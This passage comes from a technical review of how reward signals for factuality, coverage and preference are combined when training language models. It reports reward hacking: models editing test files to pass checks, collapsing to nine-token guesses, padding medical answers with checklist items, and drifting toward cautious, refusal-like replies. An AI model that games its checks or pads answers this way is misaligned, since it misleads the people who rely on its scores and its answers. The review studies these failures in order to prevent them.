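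The creative writing results are harder to explain, since a story doesn't need sources. The researchers conjecture that strict grounding rewards push a model into a cautious style close to refusal, and that models trained on another model's reasoning are especially prone to this. They leave a proper test to future work.

The training prompts may be a more direct cause. Half of them came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that includes many requests for fiction. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, ran a classifier on a sample of 1,000 conversations and put 61.9% of the English ones in a category that combines general assistance with creative writing. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) estimates that more than a third of the collection's English conversations ask for fiction, though the share drops to 7.1% if each user counts only once. Unless the researchers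 filtered these prompts out, somewhere between 4% and 17% of all training prompts would have asked for fiction, and the grounding reward would have applied to the responses.

The judge can mark a sentence in a story as needing no source, which should protect fiction. But if it wrongly marked one sentence in a hundred as needing a source, a 40-sentence story would fail a third of the time, and a three-sentence story only 3% of the time. A polite refusal would be even less likely to fail. Similarly, FLAME's win rate fell when its factuality pairs covered every kind of instruction.

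Length may account for some of the rest. LMSYS (2024) found that its ranking of chatbots by human preference shifted noticeably once it controlled for length and formatting, with some small models dropping well down the list. Judges that favour longer texts would mark down a model that had learned to write less, even if its prose were just as good. The same bias would inflate the scores for coverage alone, which produced by far the longest answers and did best on these two tests.

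Factuality training doesn't always damage unrelated skills. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell from 50.0% to between 43.3% and 47.5%, depending on how they treated its reasoning. MiMo-7B's score rose from 39.2% to about 50% with the same rewards. They attribute Qwen's decline to the quality of their training data, which may have been lower than that of Qwen's original training data.

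### Does a soft sum beat a gate?

The paper concludes that grounding works better as one term in a sum than as a multiplicative gate, and it reports that gates did worse. But all five rewards in its results table are single scores or sums, so the published numbers can't show whether sums work better than gates.

The results do show that adding scores together isn't enough. The proxy reward is also a sum, but the DeepSeek model had lower coverage when trained on it than when trained on grounding alone. The rewards that did well with both models included coverage, so the choice of score to add to grounding seems to have mattered more than the use of a sum.

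The three-part sum is also less soft than it sounds, because G is still all-or-nothing. The next table compares it with a gate made from the same scores, G · (0.8C + 0.2V), for five hypothetical answers.

| Answer | G | C | V | Three-part sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facts at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half the points, all supported | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| All the points, one unsupported sentence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
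| All the points, ten unsupported sentences | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All the points, all supported | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the sum, an empty answer earns the same reward as a complete answer that the judge prefers, whether the complete answer has one unsupported sentence or ten. The gate gives the empty answer nothing, so in this respect it discourages refusal more than the sum does. But like G · h, it also gives nothing to either complete answer.

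The sum's effect on guessing depends on how likely the answer is to be clean already. Suppose the list has m equally weighted points, and the answer so far has a probability P of containing no unsupported sentence. One more sentence would cover another point but has a probability ε of being unsupported. It adds 0.4/m to the reward and puts 0.5Pε at risk, so adding it pays if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{0.8}{mP}$$

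With 12 points and a 90% chance of a clean answer, the model should add the sentence only if the risk that it is unsupported is below about 7%. If the chance of a clean answer is 20%, the model can accept a risk of 33%. If that chance is below about 7%, adding even a sentence that is sure to be unsupported raises the expected reward, as long as the judge counts the point as covered.

So the three-part sum encourages the model to be careful where it can easily be accurate and to guess where it can't. Qwen's results are consistent with this. Its answers on FACTS Grounding, where it has a document to work from, became longer and were more often fully supported. When it wrote biographies from memory, each had about 17 factual sentences, and neither judge found any biography fully supported. Replacing G with the share of supported sentences would penalize every error, but none of the five rewards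 does this.

Experiments on other tasks also leave open which way of combining scores is best. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a gate that adapts during training did better than a plain sum, and that a fixed gate did worst. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), where the goal was to shorten answers without making them worse, multiplying the scores worked well, but hard thresholds made the answers too short.

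## Precision as a multiplier in a deployed customer-support agent

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (November 2026), Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues trained a customer-support agent at T-Tech with a reward that multiplies the credit for coverage by factual precision. The agent answers customers' questions about a bank's referral program, which pays bonuses for inviting friends.

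Support replies are much shorter than essays or biographies. T-Tech's human operators wrote replies with about three factual claims each. But support replies raise the same problem, because a reply can be accurate without answering the question, or answer it fully but include a payment date the agent made up.

### Turning operators' replies into a list of points

T-Tech had logs of thousands of conversations in which operators answered customers. Operators can see records that the agent can't, so an agent that imitated them would learn to state facts it couldn't check. The same problem appeared in FLAME's pilot study.

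Stoianov and colleagues built Walker, a checking program based on GPT-5.2. Walker split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 claims, compared each claim with the agent's knowledge base and customer records, and found full support for 74.8%. About half of the remaining claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete.

Only the verified claims count towards coverage. They serve the same purpose as the lists of key points in *From Refuse to Richness*, except that an operator dealing with the customer chose them. Walker is deliberately strict, and in a test on 100 examples, about a third of the gaps it reported were false alarms. Each false alarm removes a valid point from the list, so the agent gets no coverage credit for making it. The agent isn't penalized for making it either, because a separate check measures precision against the evidence the agent looked up.

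### The reward, factor by factor

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations, sampling eight responses to each. The agent can look up customer records and program rules before it answers the customer, asks a question, hands the conversation to an operator or sends it back to general routing. A response with text earns

$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + r\big)\; w_{\text{rule}}\; w_{\text{traj}}$$

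- p is factual precision, measured against the documents and records that the agent retrieved in that conversation. A true statement that it didn't look up counts as unsupported. If a response makes no factual claims, p can't exceed 0.6.
- c is coverage of the verified operator claims. A judge also rates how badly the response misses what the customer wanted, from 0 to 1, and c normally can't exceed 1 minus that rating. If the operator's reply had no verified claims, c is simply 1 minus the rating.
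- r is a bonus for looking things up, equal to 0.2pq, where q is the share of the necessary sections of the knowledge base that the agent retrieved. If the conversation requires none, q is 0.
- w<sub>rule</sub> is a penalty for breaking support rules or missing the customer's intent. It falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.4.
- w<sub>traj</sub> is a penalty for malformed or very long output. Three faults, such as ending without the required final step, each halve it, and it falls further once the agent has generated more than 5,000 tokens in total.

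GPT-5.5 assigns p and c by comparing the eight responses with one another, so p and c are grades rather than exact counts. The examples below treat them as shares for simplicity.

The formula has no general preference reward, so coverage, the intent rating and the penalties have to keep the answers useful. Training also used no KL penalty. The model could easily avoid false claims by handing every conversation to an operator, but a handoff gets no reward except under certain conditions, such as when the customer has just asked for a human. Even then, the reward is lower if another sampled response answered in text and scored higher.

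Since r also contains p, the reward before penalties is p(0.3 + 0.7c + 0.2q), capped at 1. With full coverage and full retrieval, it reaches the cap when p is 0.83, so one unsupported claim in six doesn't lower the reward. This happens only when the agent needs the knowledge base, as it did in half of the training conversations.

### Comparing the cores

Stoianov and colleagues reached this formula by changing the reward one part at a time. They tested each version on 500 conversations that T-Tech's existing bot had passed to an operator. The table's "flagged" column, which the paper calls the hallucination rate, is the share of text answers in which GPT-5.5 found an unsupported claim, a distortion of the evidence or a broken support rule. Intent match is the share of all responses that address what the customer needs. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of all conversations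 that got an unflagged text answer.

| Reward | Flagged | Intent match | Answered in text | Answered without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% | 23% |
| **Core alone** | | | | |
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% | 58% |
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 19% |
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% | 14% |
| F1 of precision and verified coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% | 55% |
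| F1 of precision and coverage of all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% | 49% |
| **With the retrieval bonus** | | | | |
| F1, no penalty | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% | 51% |
| F1, rulebook gate | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% | 66% |
| p(0.3 + 0.7c), rulebook gate | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% | 69% |
| p(0.3 + 0.7c), weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% | 82% |
| The same with w<sub>traj</sub> (final reward) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% | 81% |

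The model trained on precision alone had the lowest hallucination rate of the five cores, but it often failed to address the request. Training on coverage alone had the opposite effect. Even though the target was verified claims, that model produced more flagged answers than the untrained model because the reward didn't penalize unsupported additions.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, fell between the two. Compared with precision alone, it raised intent match by 6.5 points and the hallucination rate by 7.7 points. Counting only the verified claims lowered the hallucination rate from 39.1% to 32.5%, but it also lowered intent match.

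F1 rewards the model for repeating what operators usually say. Suppose an answer makes four supported claims and covers two of the operator's four verified points. If the model added a third point from memory without looking it up, coverage would rise from 0.50 to 0.75 and precision would fall from 1 to 0.8. F1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, whereas p(0.3 + 0.7c) would barely change, from 0.65 to 0.66.

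The two cores also differ in how they treat answers with no coverage. A customer might ask why a bonus hasn't arrived. The operator's reply makes two verified claims, that the friend hasn't made the required purchase and that the deadline is the end of the month. The agent writes three answers with four claims each. The first gives four facts about the program, all from documents the agent retrieved, but neither of the operator's points. The second also misses both points, and two of its claims are invented. The third makes both points and adds two invented claims.

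| | p | c | F1 | p · c | p(0.3 + 0.7c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, misses both points | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Half invented, misses both points | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Half invented, makes both points | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under F1 or a plain product, the first two answers both score zero, so training doesn't favor the true one. If all eight sampled answers miss the operator's points, GRPO gets no training signal about truth from that conversation. This could happen often, because an average reply contains only two or three verified claims. The 0.3 preserves a reward for accuracy in these cases, and the third answer still ranks first because it answers the customer's question.

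With the retrieval bonus and the rulebook gate unchanged, replacing F1 with p(0.3 + 0.7c) cut the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. Intent match rose by 1.4 points and the share of text answers fell by 1.6 points. With about 400 answers for each version, the roughly five-point fall in hallucination rate is only about twice the standard error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The 0.3 also gives some credit to true answers that don't address the question. Suppose the agent retrieves every necessary section and every claim in its answer is supported, but the answer completely misses what the customer wanted. That answer earns 0.5 before penalties and about 0.46 after the penalty for missing the intent. A relevant answer with the same retrieval earns 0.43 if half its claims are unsupported and it covers half the operator's points. The off-topic answer therefore scores higher unless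 another penalty applies to it.

### What the bonus and the penalties changed

The retrieval bonus was meant to correct early agents, which had almost stopped consulting the knowledge base and were answering from memory. With a weight of 0.2, it lowered the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 26.7%, but intent match fell by 8 points and the agent answered fewer customers in text. Doubling the weight to 0.4 raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that the larger bonus let answers reach the maximum reward too easily. When F1 is the core of the reward and an answer has full coverage and retrieval, it needs a precision of 0.74 to reach the maximum reward at a weight of 0.2, but only 0.61 at 0.4.

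Precision doesn't penalize a true statement that shouldn't be in the reply. For example, a reply might tell an invited friend the amount of the inviter's bonus, which matches the records but which the friend isn't supposed to learn. The researchers therefore had a judge grade each response from 0 to 1 on how well it followed the rules in the agent's instructions, and multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is the grade. This rulebook gate lowered the hallucination rate from 26.7% to 17.2%. Some of that drop may come from fewer broken rules rather than fewer false statements, because the benchmark's judge counts both.

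Professional assessors then reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned their comments into 14 yes-or-no checks. They kept the ten that the agent failed in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than operators did. Each check has a weight between 0.1 and 0.5. The weights of the failed checks add up to a severity v, along with up to 0.15 for missing the customer's intent, and the penalty becomes

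$$w_{\text{rule}} = 0.4 + 0.6\,(1 - v)$$

Failing a check with the highest weight therefore reduces the reward by 30%. When these weighted checks replaced the rulebook gate, the hallucination rate fell from 12.3% to 8.1% and intent match rose by 10 points. The new penalty directly lowers the reward when a response misses the intent, which probably explains part of the rise in intent match, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the individual checks. The penalty for long or malformed output changed each measure by at most one point.

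GPT-5.5 supplied the rewards in training and also judged the benchmark, so the agent may have learned to satisfy this specific judge. Three other models also flagged the final agent's answers less often than those of an agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5, but their rates varied widely. GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5% of the final agent's answers, while Kimi K3 flagged 1.5%. The researchers also used the same 500 conversations repeatedly to choose between rewards. The final agent's hallucination rate was 7.1% on 500 later conversations, so this reuse doesn't seem to have made the agent look much better than it is.

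Better searching wouldn't remove many of the remaining errors. On conversations that required the knowledge base, giving the final agent the correct passages lowered its error rate only from 8.3% to 8.2%. As an example of a remaining error, the researchers describe an agent that reads that a status will update within 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours.

### A preference proxy that pointed the wrong way

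Factuality training made the agent less helpful, as measured offline by intent match. The score was 89.0% for the untrained model, 80.4% for the agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5 and 71.5% for the final agent. Stoianov and colleagues had tried to protect helpfulness with another reward, based on how operators write.

They sorted past conversations into 15 scenarios and gave each scenario a template showing what a good operator's answer contains and in what order. A judge scored each response for its match to the template, s, and another scored how well it met the customer's intent, i. The blend took the place of coverage in F1:

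$$R = \min\big(1,\; F_1(p,\; 0.7s + 0.3i) + r\big)\,(0.4 + 0.6g)$$

In offline comparisons based on the templates, GPT-5.5 preferred the template-trained agent's answers to the final agent's in 74.2% of the votes that weren't ties. The researchers had checked GPT-5.5's choices against people's on 1,500 pairs of answers, and it agreed moderately well with the majority (Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer with only these results could easily have deployed the template-trained agent.

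The researchers instead tested both on live traffic for nine days, along with the imitation-trained agent, GPT-5.5 itself and the existing bot. Automation is the share of conversations that closed without a human operator. Assessors checked 800 conversations per trained agent for critical errors.

| Agent | Flagged offline | Intent match offline | Automation | Operator time per customer, relative to old bot | Critical errors |
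|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Template reward | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The agent that won the offline comparisons automated fewer conversations and saved much less of the operators' time. Intent match didn't predict the outcome either, since the final agent had the lowest score of the three but automated the most conversations.

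The trial doesn't show that the template score caused the worse result. The template reward also used the F1 core and the older rulebook gate, and its agent made many more factual errors offline. Any of these differences could have sent customers to an operator. The prediction from the offline votes was wrong. The judge had instructions to compare answers with a template, and one of the two agents had been trained to match templates. The templates had placeholders for details such as the bonus amount, so an answer could match the template well and still get the customer's case wrong.

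### The test against the old bot

T-Tech then compared the final agent with its existing bot in an eight-day randomized test, with more than 17,500 conversations in each group. Automation rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. The share of customers who got in touch again within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that the rise in automation was not simply due to more customers giving up. Assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's interactions and 25.9% of the old bot's. Customer satisfaction ratings were slightly lower with the agent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

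The gain can't be credited to the reward alone. The old bot followed a hand-built tree of questions and prewritten answers, so the test replaced the knowledge base, the tools and the model at once. In the nine-day trial, GPT-5.5 reached 85.2% automation without this training, which suggests that most of the improvement came from replacing the question tree with a capable model that could look things up. The reward's own contribution is clearer in the comparison with imitation, where automation was about two points higher with the reward and assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6% of answers instead of 5.0%.

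All of these results come from one company, one language and one subject, and from a single model that could look up information but couldn't act on a customer's account. In the weeks after deployment, automation stayed above 84%, but assessors found errors in 12.1% of the consultations they reviewed. They may have reviewed a different mix of conversations from those in the test.

### Rules that other developers have published

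Web searches turned up no 2026 system card from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that states how its developer combines factuality with preference, though one may exist. Some companies that build on open models have published more. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the full rule for the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. They separate m basic requirements, including factual grounding and correct format, from qualities such as richness and concision. If s<sub>i</sub> is the score on requirement i and U is the weighted average of the quality scores, the reward is

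$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/m} U$$

The first factor is a geometric mean, and the 0.01 keeps it above zero. Wu, Zhou and colleagues describe it as a soft gate, but how soft depends on the number of requirements. With one requirement, an answer that scores 0 on it keeps 1% of its credit for quality. With eight, an answer that scores 0 on factual grounding and 1 on everything else keeps 56%. T-Tech's formula is stricter in this respect, since an answer with no supported claims gets nothing.

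RedNote's researchers also trained a model on a weighted sum of the same scores. The gated model scored higher on average at avoiding hallucinations (0.984 against 0.971) and handling retrieved evidence (0.709 against 0.586). The reward system used in training produced these scores, so they don't independently show that the answers were better. The paper argues that training on a weighted sum improves quality but worsens performance on the basic requirements, yet the model trained on the sum scored higher than the starting model on all three groups of requirements. In a live test, the gated model reduced repeat searches by 2.81% relative to the starting model, which supports the training as a whole but not the choice of a gate over a sum.

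Thomson Reuters gives each claim in a research report 1 point if the cited evidence supports it, 0.5 if the support is partial, 0.1 if it lacks supporting evidence, 0.05 if the evidence is irrelevant and 0 if the evidence contradicts it (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). The factuality score is the average. An unsupported claim therefore lowers the score nearly as much as a contradicted one, whereas binary RAR penalizes only contradictions. But a claim without its own evidence can earn full credit if it follows from claims the judge has already verified, so sound inferences aren't penalized.

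For reasoning and drafting tasks, the company's judge grades four to six aspects of quality from 1 to 7 and takes their geometric mean. Grades of 7, 7, 7 and 1 give about 4.3, compared with 5.5 for an ordinary average, so good style compensates less for a serious weakness. A draft that is the wrong type of document gets zero. The sections that define these rewards list factuality, completeness, relevance and style as separate scores, with no formula for combining them.

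## When a combined reward favours the easier score

Stoianov and colleagues chose their formula by experiment. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li and colleagues study what one can prove about a combination rule before training. Their main theorem covers rules that treat two scores alike, such as an equal-weight sum. If one score is easier to earn than the other, GRPO in their model drifts to the behaviour that earns the easier score, even if both scores measure something desirable.

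### A theorem about rules that treat two scores alike

The model has two scores, each either 0 or 1. The primary score measures what the developer cares about most, such as correctness, and the auxiliary score measures a desirable extra, such as brevity. For a given prompt, the policy can aim for the auxiliary score (the easy behaviour), aim for the primary score (the hard behaviour), or do nothing useful.

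Compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both scores, and it is the same for the easy and hard behaviours. The success rate, ρ, is the chance that the hard behaviour earns the primary score when it doesn't earn both.

| Outcome | Easy behaviour | Hard behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | η | η |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

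Let f(x, y) be the combined reward for a primary score of x and an auxiliary score of y. The average rewards are

$$E_{\text{easy}} = \eta f(1,1) + (1-\eta) f(0,1)$$

$$E_{\text{hard}} = \eta f(1,1) + (1-\eta)\big[\rho f(1,0) + (1-\rho) f(0,0)\big]$$

A rule that treats the scores alike gives the same reward for either one alone, so f(0,1) = f(1,0). Subtracting the second line from the first gives

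$$E_{\text{easy}} - E_{\text{hard}} = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

If η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a single score is worth one point, the gap is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The hard behaviour nearly always works, but its average reward is lower because the easy behaviour never fails.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then push the probability of the easy behaviour to 1 from any starting point, as long as η and ρ are below 1 and the rule gives a higher reward for earning one score than for earning none. An answer's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises. The easy behaviour's average advantage is therefore at least as high as the hard one's against any group of other answers, and strictly higher when averaged over all possible groups.

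The drift can be hard to notice at first. In a calculated example with the same η and ρ, the policy started with a 45% chance of the hard behaviour and a 5% chance of the easy one. Training first made the hard behaviour more likely, but after about 10,000 updates the easy one had a 99% chance. If the developer's real aim was a score weighted 90% primary and 10% auxiliary, the policy's average score was approaching 0.19, while the hard behaviour would have earned 0.83.

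The drift can also be very slow. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it took about a million updates from one starting point, far more than most training runs use. And if the developer values the auxiliary score more than ρ times as much as the primary one, ending at the easy behaviour is the right outcome rather than a failure.

The theorem doesn't cover products or minimums. When each score is 0 or 1, the two rules are identical and give a reward of 0 unless both scores are 1, so f(1,0) = f(0,0) and the gap is zero.

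### Crediting the second score only when the anchor passes

Li and colleagues' remedy, trust-anchored gating (TAG), makes one score the anchor and gives credit for the other only when the anchor is met. With the primary score R<sub>P</sub> as anchor and the auxiliary score R<sub>A</sub>, the reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

At λ = 1, an answer earns 1 for both scores, 0.5 for the primary score alone, and 0 otherwise. The hard behaviour now earns more on average, by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ), which is 0.405 in the example. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then lead to the hard behaviour for any positive λ, as long as the hard behaviour sometimes succeeds and η is below 1.

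T-Tech's core formula, p(0.3 + 0.7c), has the same form, with precision as the anchor and λ = 7/3. Its scores are grades between 0 and 1, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

Developers often already know which score should be the anchor. When they don't, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the starting model on each score alone for 300 steps, then measuring how far each copy has drifted. The score whose copy drifted least becomes the anchor, and joint training restarts from the original model.

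They measure drift by the reverse KL divergence per token, computed on text that the trained copy writes. The choice of text matters because the original model almost never used a shortcut such as answering every problem with a bare number. The trained copy's text is full of the shortcut, so the divergence is large, but a divergence computed on the original model's text can miss it. For Qwen3-4B, the reverse KL was 4.18 for the brevity copy and 1.01 for the correctness copy. Measured on the original model's text, the divergence was lower for the brevity copy (0.15) than for the correctness copy (0.68).

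Correctness won the election in every test, but the method assumes that at least one score has no such shortcut. Li and colleagues also warn that a score can cause little drift and still fail to match what the developer wants.

### Tests in mathematics and code

In the main mathematics test, an answer earned the auxiliary score if it was under 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts, and the last column is the share of all answers that are both correct and short.

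| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Constraint on brevity | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Scores standardized separately | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

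With every rule except TAG, the model trained on both scores learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens. With TAG, it still reasoned, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained only on correctness. (The untrained model's low score is probably due to the limit of 512 tokens, which would have cut off many of its answers.)

We can use the rates Li and colleagues report to calculate the rewards three of these models would receive under each rule. The highest reward in each row is in bold.

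| Rule | Trained on correctness only | Trained on the equal sum (guesses) | Trained with TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.35 | **0.60** | 0.57 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | **0.47** | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Minimum, or product | 0.12 | 0.21 | **0.33** |
| TAG with λ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.21 | **0.39** |

Guessing earns the most under the equal-weight sum, but training also led to guessing under the weighted sum and the minimum, where it doesn't earn the most. With the weighted sum, this is probably because, as described earlier, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight whenever no answer in a group is correct. The minimum gives nothing for a correct but long solution, and only 0.3% of the untrained model's answers were both correct and short, so the first answers to earn anything may have been lucky guesses. TAG gives half credit for a long correct solution, so the model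 can learn to solve the problems before it learns to be brief.

The constraint required at least half of the answers to be short, so it didn't test the constrained method described earlier, which would set a minimum for the hard score. Once the model met this requirement, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps. Training continued on correctness alone, but the model didn't recover. A small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse either, and a large one stopped the model from learning.

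The weighted sum sometimes worked. Li and colleagues also tested a deliberately flawed auxiliary score that rewarded any negative final answer. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 from correctness alone, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040. The brevity test also did less damage to the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose single-attempt accuracy was 0.579 with the sum, 0.663 with TAG and 0.708 with correctness alone.

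The results for programs were similar. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.350 when the reward combined test results with a bonus for fast programs, 0.595 with TAG and 0.593 with the tests alone. All of these experiments use mathematics or code, where a checker can verify an answer, not long-form factual answers.

### Which score is easier when one is factuality

Applying the theorem to factuality is therefore an inference, and it depends on which score the model can earn more reliably, which will often be the style score. An instruction-tuned model already writes fluently about almost any subject, but whether its claims are true depends on what it knows. When the subject is obscure, ρ is small and the gap is close to its maximum, so a rule that treats the two scores alike would lead to fluent answers with invented details.

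But if an answer with no claims counts as free of errors, precision is the easier score, because the model can get full precision every time by giving an empty answer. Suppose a full answer of 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, as calculated earlier, and wins half of its comparisons with a reference answer, whether or not it contains errors. An empty answer always passes the factuality check and never wins a comparison. The average rewards are as follows, where G is the all-or-nothing factuality score and V represents a win.

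| Rule | Empty answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5G + 0.5V | **0.50** | 0.43 |
| TAG anchored on G, λ = 1 | **0.50** | 0.27 |
| The same, but empty answers fail G | 0 | **0.27** |
| TAG anchored on V, λ = 1 | 0 | **0.34** |

Making factuality the anchor here gives the model a stronger incentive to write empty answers than adding the two scores does. Using factuality as the anchor is safe only if empty answers fail on factuality. T-Tech's formula partly ensures this by capping precision at 0.6 for responses without factual claims.

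With an all-or-nothing score, a thin answer can still beat a full one even if empty answers fail. A thin answer of five claims has a 77% chance of passing, so even if it won only 20% of its comparisons, it would receive 0.46 under the rule in the third row, more than the full answer. This incentive is behind the collapse in length described earlier. Replacing G with the share of supported claims removes the incentive in this example, since at 95% accuracy the full answer would receive 0.71 and the thin one 0.57. A true but off-topic answer could still beat a relevant one with many errors, as it can under T-Tech's formula.

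Electing an anchor score might not help either. In Li and colleagues' three-option model, the drift from training on one score depends on how often the original model already did what that score rewards. A model that already declines many questions would drift little when trained on precision alone, so the election could make precision the anchor even though the main risk for that model is declining too many questions. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

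### A product and a sum on the same tasks

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses the product of two scores as its main reward and compares it with their sum. The first score is a check that an answer either passes or fails, such as a set of tests for a program. The second comes from a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability D that a person, rather than the model being trained, wrote the answer. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so its standard changes as the model changes.

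One task was to fix errors in Python programs. When trained on the tests alone, the model tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. Training on the product raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the sum gave similar results. Damani and colleagues explain that D rises gradually as edits get smaller, because edits closer to the original program look more human, so the model can learn to make smaller edits even when the scores are added.

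The other task was Countdown-Code, where the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by changing the test file. Models trained only on passing the tests cheated more than 96% of the time, even with earlier training on examples and a KL penalty. With the product, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The examples of good behaviour came from another language model, o4-mini, and one in ten of them showed cheating.

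The sum performed differently on this task because a cheating answer keeps its credit for passing the tests, even when the discriminator gives it a very low probability (D) of being a genuine example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and has D = 0.5, while a cheating one always passes and has D = 0.05.

| | Honest attempt | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.90 | **1.05** |
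| Product | **0.20** | 0.05 |

Multiplying the scores worked here, although taking their minimum, which gives the same result for binary scores, failed in Li and colleagues' tests. One difference is that D is a probability, so a correct answer nearly always earned some reward. The training also started from models that already passed some of the tests, whereas almost no early answer in Li and colleagues' brevity test earned both scores.

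For factuality, the comparison suggests that multiplying the two scores is most useful when the quality judge can detect answers that exploit a loophole in the verifier. If a model learned to write vague statements that no document could contradict, a judge that penalized vagueness would lower their reward. But a judge that scores only style can't detect an invented date. A fixed judge also can't adapt as the discriminator can. In the Countdown runs that multiplied the scores, cheating briefly increased around step 30, then fell again, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognize it.

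### Summed checklists in clinical consultation

A reward that adds up checklist items gives the model many easy ways to score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used such a reward to train Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. For each question, a judge checked the answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

The researchers then measured the model's coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on the question-specific criteria in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Appropriateness was its score on separate physician-written criteria, held out from training, which check whether an answer gets the important decision right for that particular user. After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judge models that saw no criteria also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66%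 of comparisons and the other in 94%.

After training, the answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, advice to call 911 first appeared more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

The researchers saw the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Mentioning a concrete item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and it takes much less skill. This is the same incentive as in Li and colleagues' theorem, though the paper doesn't prove that training must follow it.

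Their remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. A dimension counts only if all its criteria hold. Each dimension also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that makes it fail whatever else the answer contains. The reward is a weighted sum over the dimensions.

Grouping changes what an easy criterion is worth. If the criteria in dimension k hold independently with probabilities p<sub>j</sub>, and the dimension has a share W<sub>k</sub> of the total weight, a small rise in p<sub>i</sub> increases the expected reward at a rate of

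$$W_k \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

Suppose a dimension has three equally weighted criteria, one of them easy, and earns credit only when all three are met. If the other two are each met 30% of the time, meeting the easy one adds only 27% as much reward, on average, as it would if the criteria were summed. If they are each met 90% of the time, it adds 2.4 times as much. The model therefore gains more by completing a dimension than by collecting easy points from several.

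| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed criteria, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
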